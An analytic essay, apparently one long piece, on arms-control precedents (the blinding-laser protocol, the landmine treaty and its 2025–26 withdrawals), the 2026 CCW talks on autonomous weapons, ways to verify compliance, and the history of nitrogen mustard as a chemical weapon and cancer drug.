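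Article 1 forbids states to use lasers that are "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. The ban covers only lasers designed to damage "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The article also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone.

The delegations disagreed about the word "specifically". The American delegation took it to include lasers for which blinding was one of several functions. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army keep a blinding laser by giving it a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, so the article mentions blinding both as a sole function and as one of several.

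Under Article 2, states must take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. An earlier draft prohibited using lasers to blind people. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face a war crimes charge, so the negotiators placed the duty on the state instead.

Article 3 still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if somebody goes blind as an "incidental or collateral" effect. Armies can also use dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception for optical equipment does not cover a laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars. The beam would pass through the lenses without damaging them and burn his eyes, so the blinding would be direct.

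Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that is seriously disabling, and adds a threshold of 20/200 vision. A person below that threshold cannot see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that the scale suited cataracts better than laser burns, but several governments insisted on a number so they could tell whether someone had broken the rule.

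The protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require a verification system and that there was no time to negotiate one. A state can therefore build and store blinding lasers without breaking the protocol, as long as it never uses them or passes them on.

### Why states accepted the laser ban

Few governments were interested when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding laser weapons in 1986, because most thought they were science fiction. Others asked whether it was not better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that as late as January 1995 an American delegate said the difficulties of a protocol would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

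Two products changed the argument by showing governments that blinding lasers were real and would spread quickly. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban on weapons designed to blind, while stressing that its other lasers were vital. It also cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. The final text of the ban closely follows the announcement's wording.

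Armies gave up little under the ban, since they kept the lasers they relied on and could still dazzle an enemy who was aiming at them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the ban's success to its narrow wording, and as of 2022 they knew of no army that had fielded the banned weapon.

Negotiators could copy this wording in a protocol forbidding autonomous weapons designed, as their sole function or as one of several, to select and attack people. The phrase "one of several" would matter even more than it did for lasers, because the same drone can carry one target profile for tanks and another for soldiers. But a laser's power and optics reveal something about its purpose, unlike a drone's airframe. An army could also lose more by giving up these weapons than by giving up lasers, particularly if it is short of pilots.

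### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

The 1997 landmine treaty was a response to a weaker rule that had failed. The CCW's original mine protocol allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines if they kept them away from civilians, for example by fencing or marking minefields. Many armies ignored this requirement. By the mid-1990s, according to Scharre and Lamberth, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a full ban at the CCW's 1995 conference, where any state could block a decision. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed the treaty in 1997.

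The treaty covers mines set off by people but not those set off by vehicles, even if the vehicle mines are rigged to kill anyone who tries to remove them. States have therefore already drawn roughly the same line for mines that the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons, between those that target people and those that target vehicles.

The treaty greatly reduced stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 have cleared all known minefields. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used mines banned by the treaty only once between its adoption and late 2025, in Afghanistan in 2002.

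Then five members left, the first to do so:

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | After Finland | 20 August 2025 | February 2026 |

*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) gives the dates when states joined, and *Landmines* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) gives the dates when they gave notice of withdrawal. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, unless the state is at war by then.

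In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), they said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly since their countries joined the treaty. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", and promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war. They did not claim that mines had become less dangerous to civilians. UN News (2025) reported that Finland also cited the change in security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

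Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, some of them dropped by drones. In December 2025 Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines and let commanders decide where to deploy self-deactivating types.

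Production is returning too. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that members destroyed under the treaty. Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The departures from the treaty do not explain this figure, because half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, and many of those in Syria were refugees returning to land that was already mined.

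Lebanon and two Pacific states have joined the mine ban treaty, which still has 162 members. Most of the members that left had given up their mines when a Russian attack seemed unlikely, and Russia had never promised to give up its own. Such states would probably be among the first to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia stayed outside it.

The ban on producing mines still slowed rearmament after the states left the treaty. Finland has no mines to lay and does not expect to make any until about two years after its exit. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would delay rearmament less. An army that had deleted its targeting software could reinstall a saved copy in an afternoon, although it would need longer to test the weapons and retrain its soldiers.

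### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts to limit weapons, from the medieval Church's ban on crossbows to modern treaties. They conclude that states want to limit a weapon when its horror outweighs its military value, and that military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states keep them because they are so useful. Whether a limit lasts depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it in combat, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to cooperate.

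The table applies most of these conditions to three sorts of autonomous weapon. The ratings are rough, and they are not Scharre and Lamberth's.

| Condition | Weapons that target people | Weapons that target vehicles | Weapons that target missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of letting the machine choose | Moderate, since pilots can do most of the work | High far behind the front | Very high, since people are too slow |
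| Horror | High | Moderate | Low |
| Clear line | Fairly clear | Unclear | Clear |
| Possible to obey in combat | Mostly | Only if the rule allows for lost links | Yes |
| Possible to check | Barely | Barely | Barely, but it matters less |

**Military value.** A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would let armies keep their piloted drones, much as the protocol on blinding lasers let them keep laser rangefinders. The ban would weaken armies most when many soldiers attack at once and there are too few drone pilots to respond. A ban on autonomous weapons that target vehicles would weaken them most at long range, where a drone may have no link to its pilot when it finds a convoy. Hardly anyone proposes banning automatic missile defence, and more people would die on the side that obeyed such a ban.

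**Horror** is partly a matter of history and habit. Scharre and Lamberth admit it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. People may come to feel the same horror at a machine that hunts human beings, but piloted drones already chase individual soldiers in Ukraine, and neither army has given them up. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions treats automatic targeting of vehicles as a safety feature. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target. Australia wanted the exemption for an anti-tank shell it already owned.

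The rule "no gas" worked better than rules about when armies could bomb cities, because everybody could tell when somebody had broken it. "No machine may choose a person as its target" is nearly as simple, but it still needs a definition that settles whether it covers soldiers riding in a lorry, or software that highlights soldiers for a pilot to choose. A simple rule for vehicles is harder to find, because a civilian lorry can look exactly like a military one. Technical detail can also create loopholes. In 1899 states banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released the gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise negotiators to define a new weapon by its purpose, as the protocol on blinding lasers does.

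**Obeying rules in combat.** Between the world wars, states agreed that a submarine should not sink a merchant ship until the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to arrange this could easily be sunk itself, and the rule collapsed in wartime. A rule that a pilot must be able to abort every attack until impact might collapse for a similar reason, because jamming would make it impossible to abort attacks by most radio-controlled drones. A rule that a person must choose each human target is more likely to last, because armies can use terminal guidance or fibre-optic cable to obey it under jamming.

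Inspectors cannot see what a drone's software will direct it to attack, so Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. That would be much easier to check, but Ukraine makes millions of these drones a year and would not give them up while Russia has them. The laser protocol has lasted without inspections, probably because nobody gains much by cheating.

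A weapon is easier to limit when few states have it. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit long-range missiles because hardly any other states had them. Small drones are cheap and their parts are widely sold, so a ban would need far more members, and armed groups would not sign it. Fear of retaliation can restrain states even without a treaty. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with gas. Two armies with similar drones might hold back from letting them hunt soldiers autonomously for the same reason, but an army fighting villagers armed with rifles would have no such retaliation to fear.

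These conditions favour banning autonomous weapons that target people over banning those that target vehicles, but regulating anti-vehicle weapons will not be easy. The CCW's rules on where armies could lay mines are a bad precedent for limits on where and when a drone may search for tanks. Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules work better in peacetime, when armies are deciding what to build, than during a war. A treaty could therefore require every such drone to have a built-in timer and geographic boundary, rather than rely on a commander to set sensible limits under fire. An army could still remove these limits, but only deliberately, and a recovered drone with a disabled timer would be some evidence that it had done so.

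States find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, but they may not take the danger seriously until somebody builds one. The negotiators who banned blinding lasers had a few months between the first sales brochure and the first deliveries. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, that interval may already be over for autonomous weapons.

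## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and the problem of checking compliance

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, at first in informal meetings and from 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for what these weapons do. A review conference in 2021 could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), which left open whether the result would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. In November another review conference gave the group two years to turn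 the elements into an instrument, again without deciding whether it would be binding.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because a drone that needs a person's approval for each attack can look exactly like one that doesn't.

### What the experts agreed

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that finds, chooses and attacks a target without human intervention. The adopted definition is similar, and it excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents.

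Shortly before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In his reading, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the group had rejected proposals to base it on what the weapon was designed to do. A maker therefore can't avoid the definition by selling a drone as piloted if it can also choose targets by itself. Like the Pentagon, he counted a group of targets as chosen by people only if they had identified that particular group, rather than just a class of targets.

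His reading leaves unclear whether a drone is "capable" of choosing targets if it would first need a software update. Counting such drones would extend the definition to a great many ordinary ones, but excluding them would let an army store piloted drones and keep the update on a memory stick.

The adopted elements require a responsible human chain of command and do not allow responsibility to pass to a machine. Armed forces should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. A commander who marks an area on a map, sets a time limit and picks a target profile for tanks would probably satisfy these provisions without approving any individual attack. Türkiye put on record that it does not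 read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

Several stricter provisions were dropped along the way. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft. At a September meeting to prepare for the review conference, delegates listed provisions removed after that draft. Their remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

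| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted elements |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature | Suitable limits on types of target |
| Unpredictable weapons | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No specific ban |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Required | Removed |
| Legal review after a modification | Included | Removed |

No recent draft banned weapons that target people, the ban the ICRC wanted most. Delegates also disagreed about what other prohibitions remained. France praised the text's "clear prohibitions", while Cuba regretted that prohibitions had gone. The ICRC told the meeting that the report recalls general rules of the law of war. This probably explains the disagreement, because the report does contain prohibitions, but most of them already bind states.

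Dropping the review of modified weapons leaves a large gap, because an army can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon with a software update. The gap may not last, since the United States and France said this subject needs more work. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not say which.

### The review conference of November 2026

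The conference opened on 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can stop a decision. Delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working.

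They did keep discussing autonomous weapons, and had several proposals for what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. They argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements as they went, without another round of discussion first. 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the outcome:

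| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

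The talks ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning. The Greek news site Infocom reports that negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words. One of them was apparently "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations objected to it and that the parties settled on "develop". Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, relayed his account from the Swiss broadcaster RTS in *Countries Agree to Develop Int’l Framework on Autonomous Weapons*.

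Under the mandate, the group must draw up by consensus an instrument that sets out which rules of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those rules. It must also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. Its 2028 report will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

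This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument "is still open", according to the Turkish news site Anews. But the group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so a state that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. As of May 2026, 111 of the 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

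The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. Ten days of meetings should cost $348,700.

### Who blocked a binding mandate

The conference's final document names no objector, and press accounts differ on which countries to blame. LB.ua, a Ukrainian site relaying The Guardian, writes that Russia hindered stricter limits by dragging out the talks, and that the United States also did not support binding rules. Infocom likewise attributes the weak outcome to Russia. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

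The official statements show that Russia was not the only state opposed to new binding rules. In September its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". The American delegate was vaguer that day and mostly asked for more time, but the United States argued openly for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November. Türkiye, which the press accounts leave out, had told the expert group that its work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Israel said only that the report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome.

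Russia therefore did the most to disrupt the procedure, but it probably did not decide the result, because the conference could not have ordered negotiations on a protocol unless the United States gave up its own position. Infocom quotes a diplomat from a country that wants new law as calling the outcome "disappointing, but it could have been much worse".

### What states and campaigners want

The United States argues that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argues in its working paper that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, but if governments can easily revise a document, they can also easily loosen it, as they can their own policies.

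Russia agrees that the law of war fully covers autonomous weapons, and expects them to reduce harm to civilians. It accepts human control but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also opposes moving the subject out of Geneva, where it has a veto that it would lack in most other forums.

Israel has argued in earlier rounds that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. It calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and is willing to keep talking there.

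China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supported the continued development of rules and wanted a mandate everyone could accept. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described this to The Straits Times as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but one of the features it listed for them was that nobody could stop them once launched. An army would hardly want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

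Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, which does not explain why. This seems surprising because Ukraine plans drones that can find and destroy targets without human involvement. But Ukraine could still decline to join a protocol, and a ban limited to weapons that target people might not affect most of its plans.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also worries that after a war, armed groups or criminals might get hold of such weapons, or police might use them, although human rights law allows police lethal force only as a last resort. It wants a treaty to restore the rule limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature.

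Campaigners share most of these aims but are less patient about procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and says one year is enough to negotiate it. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

Singapore offered the best argument for waiting. Its delegate said that many people regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that one without the states that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. But if a treaty has to wait for those states, they can delay it for as long as they like by staying out. Two more years of talks will be useful if they bring the United States or China closer to accepting a rule. If they don't, armies will have spent that time buying the weapons.

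### Votes in New York and ways around the veto

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so nobody can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

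Support for the resolutions has barely changed as they have become more demanding. The first mainly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report, but the 2026 draft called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States voted for the first but joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting against the latest. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

The resolution that 163 states voted for asks for an "instrument", which may be non-binding, so some of those states may not want a treaty. The campaign's count of 130 is a better measure of support for binding law. In Geneva, only about 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to Khaama Press. That number is lower partly because many UN members have never joined the CCW.

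Supporters have three ways around the veto. The first is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agree, which now means at least 65, the UN must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 parties that have called the draft elements a good enough basis for negotiations. Some of them may have meant negotiations by consensus, though, and could hesitate to call a conference over others' objections. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so an opponent that attended could claim a veto there too. Panama has suggested exploring this route.

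The General Assembly could also start negotiations itself, or willing states could meet elsewhere, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Either route would produce a text faster, and probably a stricter one, but the main producers of these weapons might never sign it. South Africa wants binding rules but warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. Stop Killer Robots considers starting negotiations more important than where they are held.

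A treaty without the main producers would still have some effect. Its members could refuse to buy the weapons, host them or supply their parts, and an ally that fights alongside them would have to take those refusals into account. But the treaty would do little to protect soldiers from drones made by a country outside it, such as Russia.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Arms inspectors usually count physical objects such as missile silos, which are large, fixed, and visible to satellites. But a legal autonomous weapon may differ from an illegal one by a single line in a settings file, which determines whether the drone waits for an operator's approval before it attacks.

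Suppose the army lets inspectors at a depot read that file, and they find it set to "wait". After they leave, a technician could change the setting on 500 drones the same day. A second inspection would find the change only if it was unannounced. Reading the rest of the software would not help much, because modern image recognition runs on a neural network, a large table of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers which objects the drone will attack.

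Inspectors could instead test the drone, for example by flying it without an operator over a range with a dummy tank to see whether it attacks. But software can detect a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did when it cut emissions only in the laboratory.

Armies also have good reasons to refuse access. An enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could disguise his tanks to avoid detection. When Türkiye accepted the expert group's report, it stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

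Evidence from the battlefield is ambiguous too, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) notes that public information often does not show how much a person was involved in an attack. Engineers who take apart a wreck can establish that a drone could attack without a link to an operator. They may also learn how it was set if its memory survives, but explosives tend to destroy it.

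### Keeping records of human decisions

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance without inspecting the software. An accountable person would have to decide on every attack, and the state would have to show evidence of that decision but could keep its code secret.

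For each attack, the control station would save what the operator saw, the command he gave and the time. The army would keep this record and give the treaty's organisation a hash, a short code computed from it. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a completely different hash. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, so the organisation would learn nothing about the operation.

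If the Ukrainian crew who locked a Bumblebee drone onto a building at Borysivka had worked under this system, another state might claim months later that the drone had picked the building by itself. The organisation would then ask Ukraine for the record. Ukraine would hand over the video, which shows the pilot marking the building, and inspectors would compute its hash again. If it matched the hash lodged on the day of the attack, nobody had edited the record since.

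The scheme would work despite jamming, because the station can save the pilot's decision before the link fails. It would also need little storage. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so even if Ukraine stored one for each of the 4.5 million FPV drones it makes in a year, they would fill only 144 megabytes.

A matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged, and the record could have been false from the start. An army could let the drone choose its target and have a program press the approval button, or it could lodge no record and hope that nobody notices the attack. Filming the operator would make faking approval harder, and a crater with no matching record would be suspicious. Neither check would catch a drone that lost its link and then switched from its assigned target to another, because it could no longer report to the station.

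The record also shows that somebody approved the attack, but not whether they thought about it. The approval times could still expose the worst cases, such as one operator approving 40 targets in a minute.

A bigger obstacle is that armies would have to hand over combat footage when an enemy accused them, which few would do in the middle of a war. They might agree to release it some years later, or to let a neutral inspector view it without keeping a copy. They might be more willing to keep such records for their own investigators, as the US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require. The expert group's July draft called for traceability, which could have provided a basis for a records system in the CCW, but the adopted elements do not include it.

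Later researchers have mostly looked for something easier to observe. In their 2022 study of arms control and AI, Scharre and Lamberth consider intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about its visible behaviour, and controls on the computing power needed to train it. They acknowledge that a state could update its software after the inspectors had gone. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies a method similar to Gubrud and Altmann's to computing power. Specialised chips would save fingerprints of a neural network during training, so that inspectors could later check what a state had trained. This might work for the largest AI models, which need thousands of such chips, but a network that recognises tanks needs far fewer and could be trained in an ordinary office.

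### A simple inspection

Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. Suppose a state values secretly removing the approval step at 10, and would suffer a penalty of 50 if caught, perhaps through sanctions or because its rival does the same. The units don't matter, only the ratio. Cheating is a bad bet if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain:

chance × 50 > 10, so the chance must be above 20 per cent.

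If a state that is caught also loses its gain, the chance of being caught only needs to exceed 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or about 17 per cent.

Suppose the state has 500 drones and has altered 25 of them. Inspectors arrive unannounced, pick drones at random and use a test that is always right. Testing four drones gives them a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone, and testing five gives them a 23 per cent chance. Five tests are therefore enough to deter this state. If the test recognises an altered drone only half the time, the inspectors need to test nine.

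The arithmetic is encouraging mainly because it leaves out practical difficulties. It assumes that the altered drones are still altered when the inspectors arrive. If the army gets an hour's warning and can restore the legal software, inspectors have almost no chance of detecting the change, however many drones they test.

It also assumes that the test never flags a legal drone. If the test wrongly flags 2 per cent of legal drones, an inspection of five drones from an honest army will flag at least one about 10 per cent of the time. The army will deny breaking the rules, but inspectors can't rely on its denial because a guilty army would say the same.

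States caught cheating may also go unpunished. If other states punish only half of the cheats they catch, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles to 40 per cent. The CCW has no inspectors, and the November mandate does not provide for any.

Finally, the gain can change. In peacetime, removing the approval step may be worth little to an army with plenty of pilots. But a state that is losing a war may value it at 60, and then even certain detection and a penalty of 50 would not deter that state.

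## A chemical weapon that became a cancer drug

Unlike the CCW, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and it covers substances that both doctors and armies want. One of the chemicals it controls most tightly is nitrogen mustard, a relative of First World War mustard gas. Doctors first injected it into a cancer patient in 1942. It is probably the best historical example for Kurzweil's argument that banning a dangerous technology would cause deaths by delaying medical progress.

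### The first patient

Researchers had clues long before 1942. *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* describes how Edward and Helen Krumbhaar examined soldiers gassed in the First World War and found depleted bone marrow and shrunken lymph nodes. In 1929 Isaac Berenblum, a pathologist in Leeds, put mustard gas on mice to irritate their tumours and make them grow faster, but the tumours grew more slowly. Memorial Hospital in New York then tried mustard gas on 13 patients with cancers at or near the surface of the body. HistoryNet's *Debunking the legend that chemotherapy came from a WWII tragedy* calls that trial a success, while the haematologist Lichtman, in *The first effective chemotherapy for cancer*, says it was unsuccessful. The hospital did not pursue the treatment after 1931.

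The next attempt came from military research. In 1942 the US government, fearing German gas attacks, paid Yale to study war gases and look for antidotes. Two Yale pharmacologists, Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman, worked on nitrogen mustard and found that it damaged bone marrow, lymph tissue and the lining of the gut. A colleague gave them one mouse with an advanced lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph system. Its tumour began to shrink after two doses, and the mouse lived 84 days after receiving the tumour, which Gilman considered remarkably long.

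Their first human patient, known only as J.D., was a Polish-born factory worker in his late forties with a lymphoma that had come back after radiation. By August 1942 he could not move his head, and his chart described his outlook as "utterly hopeless". He agreed to try the drug and received the first dose on 27 August. According to Yale New Haven Health's *Newly found records detail birth of chemotherapy at Yale* (2011), he was eating and sleeping more easily within days, and after a month his doctors could find no cancer. According to Hektoen International (2025), the tumour returned by mid-October, a second course helped briefly, and a third, begun on 6 November, had no effect.

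J.D. died on 1 December, 96 days after the first injection. According to HistoryNet, he probably would not have lived that long without the drug, though nobody knows how long he would have survived untreated. The drug had also been killing his white blood cells since September, and his bone marrow was failing when he died.

### What the doctors could publish

Wartime secrecy kept the drug's name out of J.D.'s records, and the hospital then misplaced them. Two Yale surgeons found the records in 2010, and Christakis (2011), in *The Birth of Chemotherapy at Yale*, notes that they differed from earlier accounts. The 1946 account relied on memory and got even J.D.'s occupation wrong. Other versions still circulate. MDedge's *First FDA-Approved Chemo Agent Turns 60* dates the treatment to early December 1942, after J.D. had died.

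The military let researchers publish in 1946. In April, Gilman and a colleague described the first six patients in *Science* and said that doctors had treated about 150 in all, though most of the results were still secret. In September, *Nitrogen mustard therapy* (Goodman, Wintrobe and colleagues, 1946) reported on 67 patients from hospitals in four cities. Most were in the late stages of their disease and had already had radiation. Several improved dramatically, especially those with Hodgkin's disease, a kind of lymphoma. Doctors in Chicago and Manchester independently reported similar results.

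These reports had no comparison group, but tumours this advanced rarely shrink by themselves, so the drug clearly had an effect. Its long-term benefit to patients was less clear. In *Nitrogen Mustard Therapy*, Bortz and Haden described 16 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. A man of 22 who had had Hodgkin's disease since childhood gained 12 pounds in a month, and his swollen glands disappeared. A man of 55 got worse a month after his first course and died during his second.

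### Why a poison can treat cancer

Nitrogen mustard attaches to DNA and can link the molecule's two strands together. A cell has to separate the strands to copy its DNA, so a cell with linked strands cannot divide properly and usually dies. The drug does most damage to tissues whose cells divide often, including many cancers but also bone marrow and the lining of the gut. J.D.'s remission and his falling blood count therefore had the same cause, and the damage that the Krumbhaars saw in gassed soldiers was a clue to the treatment.

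The first remissions were short because the cancer cells that survived treatment regrew the tumour. If a tumour has 100 billion cells and a course of the drug kills 99.9 per cent of them, 100 million remain. That is too few for a doctor to feel, but after their number doubles ten times, the tumour is back to its old size. If some of the survivors resist the drug, the next course will kill a smaller share.

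Doctors got around this by combining drugs. About 25 years after the first trials, nitrogen mustard became part of a four-drug treatment that could cure advanced Hodgkin's disease. Chemists also developed related drugs that were easier to use, such as cyclophosphamide, which doctors still prescribe for several cancers and to suppress the immune system, according to *T‐cell modulation by cyclophosphamide for tumour therapy*.

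### Bari

In popular accounts, chemotherapy began with the German bombing of the Italian port of Bari on 2 December 1943. The attack destroyed the *John Harvey*, an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany used gas first. Hospital staff did not know about the gas and left patients in contaminated clothes. Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015) reports 628 military and merchant navy casualties of the gas, of whom 69 died within two weeks, but nobody counted the civilian casualties.

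Stewart Alexander, an army doctor, identified the gas and studied the dead. He saw that it had stopped certain cells from dividing and suggested it might do the same to cancer cells. J.D. had received his first dose 15 months earlier, though many textbooks have since named Alexander's work as the origin of chemotherapy.

The legend was already around a few years after the war, when Bortz and Haden credited Bari. Secrecy probably helped it spread, because doctors could hear about the explosion before they could read about the Yale patients. *Evolution of Cancer Pharmacological Treatments at the Turn of the Third Millennium* inflates the death toll to almost a thousand and gives the cargo as nitrogen mustard, when it was the older sulphur mustard.

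Bari did add evidence from a large number of people, and it may have helped raise money. Jennet Conant, who wrote a book about the disaster, argues that Alexander's report and the Yale trial together persuaded Cornelius Rhoads, the director of Memorial Hospital, that mustard compounds could treat cancer. In 1945 Rhoads got two General Motors executives to fund a cancer research institute. American regulators approved nitrogen mustard as a drug in 1949. But Rhoads already had the Yale results, so it is hard to tell how much difference the report made.

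### The same chemical under the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose, under what is known as the general purpose criterion. Under Article II of the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes and enforces, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include medicine, research, industry, farming, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

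*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's treaty office, the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the second condition, on type and quantity, guards against abuse of the first, on intent. A government could claim that 50 tonnes of nitrogen mustard were for its hospitals, but no hospital system could use that much.

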